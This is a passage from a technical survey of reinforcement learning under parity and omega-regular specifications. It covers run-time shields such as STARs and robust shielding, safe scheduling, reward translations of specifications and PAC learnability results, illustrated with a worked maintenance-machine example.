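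Their algorithm does not handle parity. For almost-sure parity, one could make the initial deletions, allow stopping only in weakly good components, and set the payoff for stopping in each to the value of the best good end component it contains. This would be the learning counterpart of the algorithm for known probabilities.

A controller with only one run can still avoid a bad choice if someone who knows the environment helps. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask what a mentor would do in the current state. The agent asks in unfamiliar states and otherwise relies on what it has learned in similar ones. Its regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. In the showroom, one question is enough to choose correctly if the mentor knows that A is better. But regret here is measured against the mentor's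 reward, so the target falls to 0.2 if the mentor would buy B.

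## From safety shields to shields for parity, 2015 to 2026

A shield is a program that watches a controller at run time and blocks or replaces actions that would endanger the specification. The controller can be anything, including a neural network that nobody fully understands. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues describe shielding as a run-time enforcement method that makes reinforcement learning provably safe. Most shields enforce safety requirements. Shields for parity are more recent and need a different design.

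### Computing the safe actions first

In the version of the maintenance machine where a failed repair can send it to the scrapyard, the requirement could be that it never ends up there. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) calls a state safe if the controller has a strategy that keeps the run in safe states whatever the environment does. An algorithm can find these states by working backwards from the scrapyard. As in the deletions for parity, this rules out repair and then *fast*, and leaves *slow*, *service* and *rest*.

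From then on, any learner can choose among the remaining actions. Every safe action leads to a state that again has a safe action, so no sequence of safe choices can break the rule. Conversely, a strategy that never breaks the rule uses only safe actions. The learner therefore faces an ordinary learning problem on a smaller MDP, and the best strategy there is also the best safe strategy in the original. Křetínský and colleagues describe earlier papers that work in these two phases, including those by Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) and by Junges and colleagues (2016).

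*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, describes two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose first and replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

Engineers must also decide whether to apply the shield during training or only afterwards. A shield applied during training stops the learner from ever trying an unsafe action. But *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers must then compute a new policy whenever the requirement changes. If the shield is added after training, they can replace it and keep the policy. Training is then unprotected, though, so a controller that has to learn on the real machine needs its shield from the first step.

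Current tools automate much of the work of shielding. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates a model of a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. In one test environment, the ground is slippery and the shield keeps the agent away from lava.

### Learning to schedule without missing a hard deadline

*Safe Learning for Near-Optimal Scheduling* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020) combines safe actions with a guarantee on what the controller learns. The controller is a scheduler that divides a processor's time among tasks that keep producing new jobs. Jobs of hard tasks must never miss a deadline, while a missed deadline of a soft task only incurs a penalty. The scheduler is given the deadlines and the possible arrival and running times, but not the probabilities of those times.

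One of their examples has one hard task and one soft task. Each produces a job every three time units, due two units later. The hard job takes one unit. The soft job takes one unit with probability 0.4 and two units with probability 0.6, and missing its deadline costs 10. The hard job leaves only one unit for the soft job before the deadline, so the best safe schedule misses 60 percent of the soft deadlines, at an average cost of 0.6 · 10/3 = 2 per time unit. A schedule that ignores the soft task is also safe, but its average cost is 3.33 per time unit.

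Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that the safe states of such a system always form a single maximal end component. From any safe state, jobs can arrive in a pattern that eventually makes all tasks release a new job at the same moment, as they did at the start. A bad choice for a soft task therefore never does permanent damage, and the methods for a single end component apply.

Staying safe can still keep the scheduler from learning. The scheduler finds out how long a job takes only if the job finishes, and in the small example no safe schedule ever finishes a soft job of two units. The paper therefore requires the safe region to be "good for sampling": for each soft task, there must be a safe state in which a new job arrives and the scheduler can guarantee to finish it without risking a hard deadline. An algorithm can check this condition in advance, in time polynomial in the size of the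 safe region. If it holds, the scheduler can learn all the distributions to any desired accuracy, with probability at least 1 − γ, and never miss a hard deadline while learning.

Learning takes far fewer steps than in the general 2018 analysis because the scheduler estimates two distributions per task instead of every transition of the MDP. When all tasks are soft, the number of steps needed for an accuracy of e is at most

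n · T · D · ln(4Dn/γ)/(2e²),

up to rounding. Here n is the number of tasks, T is the longest time between two jobs of a task, and D is the largest number of different values that this time can take. For ten tasks with T = 20, D = 5 and e = γ = 0.05, this gives about 1.7 million steps.

The MDP for such a system can be far too large to solve. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current state, and restricted it to safe actions. This method handled systems with more than 10²⁰ states. They also trained a deep Q-learning controller, a neural network that estimates the long-term value of each action. It missed some hard deadlines even after long training with very high penalties for missing them.

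### Shields built from estimated probabilities

A shield that must rule out every violation needs only the transition graph. The probabilities matter if the owner accepts a small risk.

Suppose each use of *fast* sends the machine to the scrapyard with a small probability z, and the owner accepts a total risk of 5 percent. The controller may then use *fast* 51 times if z is 0.001, but only 17 times if z is 0.003. Suppose also that the best estimate of z is 0.001, but the data do not rule out 0.003. A shield that relies on the estimate allows 51 uses, which raises the total risk to 14 percent if z is really 0.003.

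*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by building the shield from a set of possible probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence. The shield is designed for the worst case in that set. In the example, it allows 17 uses of *fast*.

The shield treats the accepted risk as a budget. For each action, the controller proposes how much of the budget to leave for each possible next state. The shield allows the action only if the expected remaining budget, under the worst probabilities in the set, is no larger than the current one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this rule allows exactly the strategies that are safe under all probabilities in the set. The set shrinks with more data, so the shield permits more. In their experiments, shields built from single estimates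 of the probabilities sometimes violated the safety requirement.

This method needs data from earlier runs or a simulator before the shield can operate. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) covers more complex models of uncertainty and lets agents learn how to manage their safety budget.

These methods concern safety requirements, whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. For parity, it is much harder to decide when a shield should intervene, although an almost-sure guarantee holds even if the probabilities are wrong, as long as the support is right.

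### Why a fixed deadline does not replace parity

The original machine has no scrapyard, so a shield of this kind has nothing to block. No single action or finite part of a run can violate parity, because the controller can always service or retire the machine later.

One workaround is to set a deadline. The machine may visit work and repair, the two states with priority 1, at most k times in total before it next reaches service. Visits to idle do not reset the count, and the controller may still retire the machine. This is a safety requirement, because a run violates it as soon as it makes visit k + 1. Any controller that obeys the rule also satisfies parity on every run. As the count approaches k, the shield blocks every action that could push it past k, until only *rest* is left. After that, the machine must stay idle.

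With this shield, the machine ends up idle forever with probability 1 and the mean payoff is 0, whatever k is and whatever the learner does. The controller has at most k − 1 attempts between two services. As with any fixed limit on failed attempts, it eventually runs out unless it retires the machine first.

A large k only postpones this. With k = 100, the controller could work slowly for 80 steps and then attempt *service* up to 19 times. It would earn about 0.58 per step and last about 43 million steps on average, or about 80 years at one step per minute. The 2018 sure-parity learner avoids retirement with high probability by raising its limit on failed attempts over time.

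The deadline would do little harm if service never failed, because the controller could always meet it, and doing so would lose less payoff per step as k grows.

### Charging a shield for its interventions

Without a deadline, the designer needs another criterion for when a shield should intervene. One option is to optimise. The designer assigns a penalty to each action the shield changes and a reward to good system behaviour, then computes the shield with the best long-run balance of the two against the worst possible controller.

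Such a balance does not automatically enforce parity. Suppose the controller always plays *fast*, and the shield loses one point for each change and gains b points for each completed service. When the shield replaces *fast* with *service*, the service succeeds half the time.

- If b = 1, each intervention loses half a point on average. The best shield never intervenes, and nobody ever services the machine.
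- If b = 3, each intervention gains half a point. The best shield replaces every action, and the machine never does any work.

A penalty that grows with the time since the last service would give a result between these extremes. The shields of Anand and colleagues also respond to how long the controller has gone without serving a requirement, although they do not solve an optimisation problem.

### STARs: shields with counters

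Anand and colleagues call their shields STARs, short for strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields. A STAR modifies a finished policy, called the nominal policy, while it runs. The shield needs the transition graph, the parity objective and the nominal policy's action probabilities, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards.

The shield is based on a strategy template, a list of conditions that together guarantee parity. The conditions come in three types:

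| Type | Requirement | Example | Effect of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | Never use it | *fast*, if a failed repair can lead to the scrapyard | Sets its probability to 0 |
| Co-live action | Use it only finitely often | *return*, if the machine has no action *service* | Lowers its probability after each use |
| Live group | If the run keeps visiting states where the group has an action, keep using actions from the group | *service*, in the original machine | Raises their probability after each missed opportunity |

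For the original machine under almost-sure parity, two live groups are enough. One contains *service*, and the other contains *return*, which brings the machine back from idle. In general, computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as computing a single winning strategy for the parity game.

The template does not specify when to use a live action, so the shield decides this with counters. For a co-live action, the counter c is the number of times the controller has used it. For a live group, c is the number of visits to the group's states since the controller last used one of its actions. If the nominal policy plays an action with probability u, the shield changes this to

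- u − g · c for a co-live action,
- u + g · c for an action in a live group.

The positive number g, which Anand and colleagues write as γ, is the enforcement parameter. The shield replaces negative results with 0 and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. It then removes every action whose probability is at or below a small threshold θ and rescales again. Because of the threshold, a live action that the controller neglects for long enough eventually gets probability 1. Operators can change g while the system runs, for example to send a robot to its charging station when the battery is low.

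Suppose the nominal policy for the machine plays *fast* with probability almost 1. After c visits to work without an attempt at service, the shield plays *service* with probability gc/(1 + gc). For g = 0.01, that probability is 9 percent after ten visits and 50 percent after a hundred. The next table gives the long-run results for x = 0.8 and p = 0.5, with θ small enough to ignore.

| g | Uses of *fast* per attempt | Steps per completed service | Mean payoff | Shortfall from 0.667 |
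|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 7 | 0.386 | 0.281 |
| 0.01 | 12.9 | 34 | 0.608 | 0.059 |
| 0.0001 | 126 | 305 | 0.660 | 0.007 |
| 0.000001 | 1,254 | 3,012 | 0.666 | 0.0007 |

For small g, the average wait for an attempt grows like 1/√g, so reducing the loss tenfold requires making g a hundred times smaller.

### When the loss can be made arbitrarily small

Anand and colleagues prove that for every ε > 0 there are values of g and θ for which the shielded policy's average reward is less than ε below the nominal policy's. The nominal policy must give every action some positive probability, and the MDP must meet these conditions:

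- The controller can satisfy the parity objective from every state.
- The transition graph is strongly connected, so every state has a path to every other.
- From every state with an odd priority, the controller can reach an even priority that outranks it. It must be able to do so surely if the shield enforces parity surely, and almost surely if the shield enforces parity almost surely.

The proof bounds how much the shield changes the policy. At each step, the shield changes each action's probability by at most g times the sum of the counters, plus θ times the number of actions. The average value of the counters has a bound that does not depend on g, so small values of g and θ keep the average change small. The loss of reward is then at most B times the average change, where B bounds how much a single action can affect all later rewards.

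This bound is very cautious. If the nominal policy plays *service* with probability 0.001, the bound on the average counter is a million. Keeping the loss below 0.01 would then require g to be about one in a billion, although 0.0001 is small enough for the machine. B also depends on the transition probabilities, so an operator who does not know them has to bound B in some other way or adjust g by trial and error.

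The theorem compares the shielded policy only with the nominal one. If training produced a policy that plays *slow* where *fast* would be better, the shielded policy has the same fault. The parity guarantee does not depend on the quality of the training.

The machine meets the almost-sure version of the conditions. Its graph is strongly connected, and only service outranks the odd priority of work and repair. The controller reaches service with probability 1 by trying repeatedly. The machine does not meet the sure version, because every attempt at service might fail.

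Under sure parity, a memoryless policy with its shield has a mean payoff of 0 for every g. With fixed g and θ, the shield needs only bounded counters, because the threshold limits the counters of live groups and a co-live action disappears permanently after at most 1/g uses. The policy and its shield therefore form a finite-memory controller. Any finite-memory controller that satisfies parity on every run retires the machine with probability 1, so its mean payoff is 0.

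In the conference version of the paper, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replace the last two conditions with the requirement that the MDP be a good end component, for both sure and almost-sure parity. This requirement is enough for almost-sure parity but not for sure parity. The machine is a counterexample because it is a good end component in which the controller can always satisfy parity surely, but its shielded payoff is 0.

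The conference version also corrects a theorem about how often a run visits states with an even priority. For sure parity with a Büchi objective, the theorem now states that suitable values of g and θ achieve any frequency up to 1/|Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. This bound is still slightly too high. A counterexample is a machine with only the states work and service and the actions *slow* and *service*, where *service* always succeeds. The shield raises the probability of *service* only after the controller misses an opportunity, so a policy that strongly prefers *slow* usually plays it once after each service. The machine then reaches service about every third step instead of every second.

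### Experiments with STARs

In a good end component, a policy that gives every action a positive probability satisfies parity with probability 1 even without a shield. Such a policy keeps returning to every state, like the random exploration in the 2018 strategies. But it may visit the important states very rarely. The experiments therefore measure how often a shielded policy visits them and how much this reduces its reward.

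Anand and colleagues generated 383 random grid worlds, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells, in which a robot earns reward in one region and must keep returning to another. They computed a policy that maximised the average reward and ignored the second region. They then ran it for 100,000 steps on each grid, once with a STAR and once with a naive method that only makes the policy more random.

At a similar average reward, the robot visited the required region much more often with the STAR than with the naive method. With the naive method, the frequency of visits stayed very low however much randomness the experimenters added, because the robot mostly wandered around the grid. Raising g reduced the reward more in the 189 grids where the two regions were far apart than in the 194 where they were close together.

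These results support directed visits over random ones. They do not establish that STARs are better than other shields, since the authors compared STARs only with a naive method of their own. The authors could not obtain the software for the most closely related shields.

The conference version adds a test on Overcooked-AI, a cooking game for several agents. The authors computed shields for game graphs with 68,000 to 2.2 million states, which took up to about an hour. The conference version also gives figures for LunarLander, which the 2025 version describes only briefly. LunarLander simulates a spacecraft whose state consists of eight continuous quantities. The policy had learned to land safely, but not necessarily on the pad. The authors computed the shield from a crude 60 × 60 grid of positions, on which each control action moves the craft by one cell. The simulated craft does not move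 this way, so the parity theorem gives no guarantee for this test.

The shield still helped. Over 200 simulated flights, the craft landed on the pad 10.5 percent of the time without a shield, 31 percent with a shield for safety alone, and 87 percent with the STAR. Successful landings took an average of 4,650 steps with the STAR, 5,868 without a shield, and 8,082 with the safety shield.

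## 2019 to 2026: reinforcement learning from omega-regular specifications

The 2018 learners and the shields enforce parity while the controller runs. Another line of research translates the specification into rewards and trains a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on them. The learned strategy should then satisfy the specification, but this approach does not enforce the specification during learning.

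### Rewards in place of a specification

Maximising the long-run average reward can favour the wrong strategy when the specification "service infinitely often" is translated in the obvious way, as a reward of 1 for each service. Suppose an owner must choose between two machines. The owner can service machine A every second step, but it has a one in ten chance of arriving broken beyond repair. Machine B always works, but the owner can service it only every tenth step. The expected average reward per step is 0.45 for A and 0.1 for B, so the learner picks A, even though A satisfies the specification with probability 0.9 and B with probability 1.

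Hahn, Perez and colleagues published a translation in 2019 that does not favour frequent visits. After each service, the learning environment sends the run to a target state with a small probability 1 − ζ, which ends the run. The learner maximises the probability of reaching this state. A run with infinitely many services reaches it with probability 1, however rare the services are, while a run with k services reaches it with probability 1 − ζᵏ. A now scores 0.9 and B scores 1. For other specifications, the method first pairs the environment with an automaton, then applies the same rule to the automaton's accepting states.

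The translation is correct only if ζ is close enough to 1. Suppose machine C arrives broken half the time and otherwise allows service forever, while machine D always works at first but breaks down for good after each service with probability 0.001. C satisfies the specification with probability 0.5 and D with probability 0. With ζ = 0.99, however, D reaches the target with probability

0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 · 0.001) ≈ 0.91,

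so the learner picks D. It picks C only if ζ is above about 0.999, and this threshold depends on D's breakdown probability. As Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, a learner that does not know the transition probabilities cannot choose ζ correctly, so in practice people use a large default value.

Discounting causes a similar problem. Most standard learners multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, for some γ below 1. Suppose γ = 0.99 and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. An action that reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9, and otherwise never reaches it, is worth 0.89. Repeating an action that succeeds with probability 0.01 at each step reaches the goal with probability 1 but is worth only 0.50, so the learner prefers the first action. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward function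 fixes this for all transition probabilities, even if the rewards depend on the entire history.

Average rewards work better for simple goals. If a small automaton gives a reward of 1 at every step after the run reaches the goal, each strategy's average reward equals its probability of reaching the goal. Alur and colleagues show that, for "infinitely often" specifications, no reward automaton designed from the specification alone works in every environment. Their proof generalises the choice between A and B.

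### Why a finite amount of data is not enough

A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, after a number of samples that it can compute in advance, its strategy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Such learners exist for discounted rewards. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that they do not exist for most specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements such as "always" and "eventually". Omega-regular specifications include everything LTL can express.

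Their argument uses two environments, each containing a machine with two buttons. One button starts the machine with probability p per press, the other destroys it with probability p per press, and otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which button does which. The goal is to start the machine eventually, and the best strategy achieves this with probability 1 by pressing the button that starts the machine until it works.

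A learner that has pressed the buttons N times without any effect can only guess. This happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and in one of the two environments the guess is wrong at least half the time. To fail with probability at most δ in both, the learner needs

N ≥ ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 presses if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number of presses computed only from ε, δ and the size of the environment is enough for every p. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. Formulas that can be, such as "stay upright for the next 100 steps", are PAC-learnable.

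Safety has the same problem. Suppose one of two machines never fails, the other fails with probability d at each step, and the goal is to avoid a failure forever. Running the reliable machine succeeds with probability 1 and running the other fails with probability 1, even if d is tiny. The learner doesn't know which machine is reliable, so there are two possible environments. Alur and colleagues use such a pair to rule out a slightly different guarantee, under which the learner may output at most N bad strategies over its whole lifetime. If d is small enough, the learner probably sees no failure during its first 2N + 1 outputs, so its data are the same in both environments. No strategy is good in both, so more than N of these outputs are bad in at least one of them. For N = one million, d = 5 × 10⁻⁸ is small enough.

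Yang and colleagues also tested existing learners on the two-button problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed to come within 0.1 of the best with probability 0.9 rose steeply as p fell.

If the support is known, a controller can solve the original button problem at once, because the support determines which button can start the machine. But suppose either button can have either effect. When a press does something, one button starts the machine with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Swapping the buttons then leaves the support unchanged, so the learner again needs on the order of 1/p presses. Knowing the support is therefore not enough when the best achievable probability is below 1.

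### Three numbers that restore the guarantee

A PAC guarantee becomes possible if the learner knows something about how slowly the environment reveals itself. Researchers have used three such numbers, shown here for the maintenance machine with x = 0.8 and p = 0.5, starting at work:

| Number | Meaning | Value for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum transition probability π_min | The smallest non-zero transition probability | 0.2 |
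| ε-recurrence time | The number of steps after which, under any deterministic memoryless strategy, a run has visited every state of some set it can never leave at least twice, with probability at least 1 − ε | 23 steps for ε = 0.05 |
| Expected conditional distance | The average number of steps a suitable optimal strategy takes to reach the goal, counting only runs that reach it | 2 steps to service |

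With π_min, the learner can tell when it has probably seen every outcome of an action. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger used this in 2019 to learn how to reach a goal.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, introduced the recurrence time T. After T steps, a run has usually revealed where it will stay forever, so a finite run can stand in for an infinite one. Their learner works in rounds:

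1. Build a model from the observed frequencies of all actions with enough samples. Treat every other action as if it led to certain success.
2. Compute the best strategy for this optimistic model.
3. Follow the strategy for T steps from the initial state, update the counts and return to the initial state.

The model is optimistic about unfamiliar actions, so the learner tries them whenever they could improve its strategy. It stops when it knows every action that its strategy can use within T steps. With high probability, the strategy's satisfaction probability is within 6ε of the best possible. The learner must know T and be able to restart, but it does not need to know the support.

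Perez and colleagues also bound T in terms of π_min. For the machine, their bound is about 18,400 steps, but T is actually 23, so a learner that knows T has a large advantage over one that knows only π_min.

In 2024, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee used the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps a successful run takes. If this distance is at most L, Markov's inequality implies that few successful runs take much longer than L steps. Stopping every run after 2(L + 1)/ε steps, which is 120 steps for L = 2 and ε = 0.05, lowers the probability of success by at most ε/2. The learner can then use any PAC method designed for runs of fixed length. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies the same reduction to games with an opponent.

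The three numbers can differ greatly. Suppose *fast* also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a harmless delay, which the model represents as an extra state. Then π_min falls to one in a million, and the recurrence time rises to over five million steps because a run must visit the new state twice. The expected conditional distance to service is still 2. This distance is insensitive to rare events that hardly affect the goal, but it does not measure what happens after the first service.

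### Guessing the missing number

In most applications, nobody knows these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, ICML 2026) has the learner guess π_min and keep lowering the guess. In stage k, the learner assumes that π_min is at least 1/2ᵏ and aims for an error and a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ each. It simulates many runs, estimates the transition probabilities cautiously, and outputs a deterministic memoryless strategy for reaching the goal.

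The guess is eventually right (at stage 3 if π_min is 0.2), and from then on each stage has a valid PAC guarantee. There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless strategies, so the best success probability exceeds the next best by a positive gap. Once 1/2ᵏ is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal strategy must be exactly optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many stages output a suboptimal strategy.

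The claim in the paper's introduction is slightly stronger than the theorems: with probability 1, every strategy after a fixed stage K is optimal. The theorems allow later mistakes with a total probability of up to 2/2ᴷ. This is negligible when K is large, but it means the last mistake comes at a random time that the learner cannot recognise.

The theoretical value of K can be very large. For an environment with four states, four actions and probabilities that are multiples of one fifth, the paper's lower bound on the gap is about 4 × 10⁻³⁵, which the learner reaches only at stage 115. In tests on nine standard benchmarks, which used a version of the algorithm with some practical changes, the median stage at which strategies reached their final quality was 2. For the dining philosophers, a classic problem about sharing resources, the strategy was optimal from stage 2, but the computed bounds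 on its success probability began to converge only around stage 16.

The result carries over to temporal logic because the maximum probability of satisfying parity equals the maximum probability of reaching the set of states from which some strategy satisfies it with probability 1. This set depends only on the support. A learner that doesn't know the support has to discover the support while learning, and may use the wrong set in its early stages. In the maintenance machine, every state belongs to the set, so there is nothing to learn about parity. The method does not address the mean payoff.

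An earlier method by Le and colleagues (2024) also converges for all of LTL. It translates the specification into average rewards and solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, Le and colleagues prove that the values converge but do not show when optimal strategies appear.

Both methods estimate the transition probabilities. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, avoid this with a variant of Q-learning, which stores one estimated value for each state and action. After each step, the learner moves the value of the state and action it just used towards the best value at the next state, without discounting. The goal has a fixed value of 1. The method stores |Q||A| values instead of up to |Q|²|A| transition probabilities. A version that replays each run backwards needed orders of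 magnitude fewer samples than the 2026 model-based method on the same benchmark collection.

The convergence proof assumes that no end component contains a non-final state. End components are a difficulty because they can keep an estimate too high. In the machine, *slow* leads from work back to work, so the estimate for work is updated from itself and may never come down. Chang and Bansal note that one can collapse each end component into a single state, but a learner must first find the end components, which requires at least the transition graph.

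### The specification first, the mean payoff second

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, March 2026) addresses the problem closest to the one the 2018 learners solve. Its learner seeks the best mean payoff among the strategies that satisfy a specification with the highest possible probability. It learns from a single run, without restarts, and does not estimate the transition probabilities.

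The method makes two main assumptions. The environment must be *communicating*, which means that it is a single end component. The specification must be an *absolute liveness* property, which means that adding any finite beginning to a satisfying run gives another satisfying run. "Service infinitely often" and the machine's full parity objective both meet this condition. "Never enter the scrapyard" does not, because adding a beginning that visits the scrapyard violates it.

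Under these assumptions, the best satisfaction probability is either 0 or 1, so the learner never has to choose between frequent success with probability 0.9 and rare success with probability 1. The impossibility result of Alur and colleagues therefore does not apply.

#### Keeping the product connected

Learning algorithms for average rewards usually need the environment to be communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other, but adding an automaton can destroy this property. For example, a machine may satisfy its objective by staying idle forever from some point on. A Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often, has to guess when that point has come. If the machine then returns to work, the guess was wrong and the automaton is stuck. The machine can still reach all of its own states, but the combined system of machine and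 automaton cannot return to its initial state.

Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its initial state and leaves the state of the Markov decision process unchanged. Finitely many resets do no harm, because a run satisfies an absolute liveness specification if it does so from some point on. A *reward machine*, which is an automaton that outputs rewards, gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, a negative reward c for each reset and 0 otherwise.

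The penalty c must be negative enough that every memoryless strategy that resets forever has a negative average reward. If all such strategies reset at least once every 50 steps on average, any c below −50 is enough. A strategy that eventually stops resetting has an average reward of at least 0. If the best average is positive, an optimal memoryless strategy must keep passing through accepting transitions, so it satisfies the specification with probability 1. As with ζ, a suitable value of c depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

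The restriction to memoryless strategies on the product matters because, without it, a controller could achieve the best possible average reward while violating the specification. For example, if the specification is "eventually stay in state a forever", the controller could stay in a for one step, leave and reset, stay for two steps, leave and reset, and so on.

#### How Differential Q-learning works

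The learner is Differential Q-learning, an existing algorithm for average rewards. It stores a value Q(s, a) for each state and action, together with an estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After action a in state s has earned r and led to s′, it computes the error

δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a),

then adds αδ to Q(s, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α and η are small positive numbers. If all values are 0, r̄ is 0.5 and the machine earns 0.6 with *slow*, the error is 0.1. With α = η = 0.1, the value of *slow* rises to 0.01 and r̄ rises to 0.501.

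For the machine's own rewards with x = 0.8, r̄ should settle at 0.667. If we set the value of *fast* to 0, *slow* has value 0.6 − 0.667 = −0.067, so playing *slow* once loses 0.067. Convergence requires suitably decreasing step sizes and infinitely many updates of every state-action pair, among other conditions.

#### Adding the mean payoff

A learner that receives only the specification rewards would retire the machine, since idling forever gives an accepting transition at every step. To include the mean payoff, Kazemi and colleagues add one bit to the reward machine:

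- While the bit is 0, the controller receives the environment's rewards. At each step, the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β.
- While the bit is 1, the controller receives those rewards minus a penalty large enough to make every step worse than any step with bit 0. An accepting transition changes the bit back to 0.

The controller can reset the automaton or the bit at any time, but doing so incurs another large penalty. It therefore spends most of its time earning rewards and must occasionally show that it can still satisfy the specification.

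In the machine with x = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the controller works fast while the bit is 0 and attempts *service* while it is 1. Its mean payoff is about 0.58 for β = 0.05, 0.647 for β = 0.01 and 0.665 for β = 0.001. In general, for every ε there is a small enough β, and for that β a large enough reset penalty, such that every optimal memoryless strategy on the product satisfies the specification with the highest possible probability and is within ε of the best mean payoff. Such a strategy needs only finite memory in the original environment.

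The paper also states that the exact optimum follows if β shrinks to 0 over time, however fast it shrinks, but this needs a further condition. If β is 1/2ⁱ at step i, the probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the bit changes to 1 only finitely often. After the last service, the machine works fast forever. If β is 1/(i + 1), the sum is infinite and the controller keeps servicing the machine, while the share of time spent on service trips still tends to 0.

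#### Experiments

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the 2019 translation and one by Bozkurt and colleagues (2020). For each method and example, they drew 200 random parameter settings and trained with each for 10 million steps without restarts. On many examples, no setting of the older methods produced a strategy that satisfied the specification. On every example, at least one setting of the new method satisfied it with probability 1, although many of its settings could still fail.

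When the two older methods could restart, all three methods found optimal strategies on ten examples with 4 to 2,592 states. The new method, without restarts, was the fastest on three and tied on one. It took 1 second on a small frozen-lake problem, compared with 20 and 10 for the others, but 16 seconds on the double-grid problem, compared with about 3 for each of the others. The authors tuned all parameters by hand. A reset penalty of 1 was enough on most examples, but one needed 150.

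They also tested the combined objective on seven small examples with 2 to 28 states. Every learned strategy satisfied its specification with probability 1. The average reward was within 0.004 of the best on six examples and 0.1 below it on the seventh. In the two-state example, where only a strategy with infinite memory reaches the exact optimum, the learned strategy's average reward was 0.999 out of 1.

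### Two recurrence requirements with different probabilities

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) replaces the mean payoff with a second specification. The controller must visit one set of states infinitely often with probability at least q and should maximise the probability of visiting another set infinitely often. For example, a robot may have to keep returning to its charging station with probability at least 0.9 while maximising the probability that it keeps returning to serve a given region.

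A deterministic memoryless strategy may be unable to combine the two. In the machine, such a strategy always plays the same action at work, so it can keep returning to service or to idle, but not both. One bit of memory that records whether the controller last visited service or idle solves this. If chance or an irreversible choice separates the two sets, the controller may also need to pick one of two strategies at random at the start, as in the earlier trade-in example. Wagner and colleagues prove that a random choice between two deterministic memoryless strategies with one extra bit is always enough.

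Their learner has a simulator that can sample any action in any state. It first finds the maximal end components, collapses them, and then solves an average-reward problem on the smaller model. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples for each state-action pair is

1/p + B/ε².

Here p is a lower bound on certain non-zero transition probabilities, and B bounds the expected time before a run enters a set of states that it will keep revisiting, under any deterministic memoryless strategy. The result is within ε of the best and misses the required probability q by at most ε. Wagner and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the formula by more than logarithmic factors.

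The term 1/p arises because the controller must discover which transitions exist. If *service* succeeds with probability p, it takes about 1/p attempts to find out that it can succeed. B does not reflect this, because a controller that always attempts *service* keeps revisiting work whether or not *service* can succeed. If the controller already knows the support, it can find the end components without these attempts.

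For the machine, B is 2, so with p = 0.2 and ε = 0.05 the formula gives about 800 samples per pair. Wagner and colleagues quote an earlier bound by Voloshin and colleagues (2022) that gives about 5 million. The bound they quote for Perez and colleagues, |Q|³|A|T³/ε⁴, gives about 500 billion in total, although that learner has to collect its samples from ordinary runs. All three figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

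### What holds while the controller learns

None of these methods restricts the controller's actions during learning in order to enforce the specification. They differ in what they guarantee when learning stops:

| Method | When learning stops | Only in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 translation by Hahn and colleagues | No general error bound | The best satisfaction probability, if ζ is large enough and the learner converges |
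| Perez and colleagues | Within 6ε of the best, with high probability, if T is known | |
| Palasamudram and colleagues | No guarantee at a stage the learner can identify | Only optimal strategies from some stage on, with probability 1 |
| Chang and Bansal | No error bound | Exact success probabilities, with probability 1, if there are no non-final end components |
| Kazemi and colleagues | No error bound | The specification with the best probability and a mean payoff within ε, for suitable β and penalties |
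| Wagner and colleagues | Within ε of the best, with high probability, if p and B are known | |

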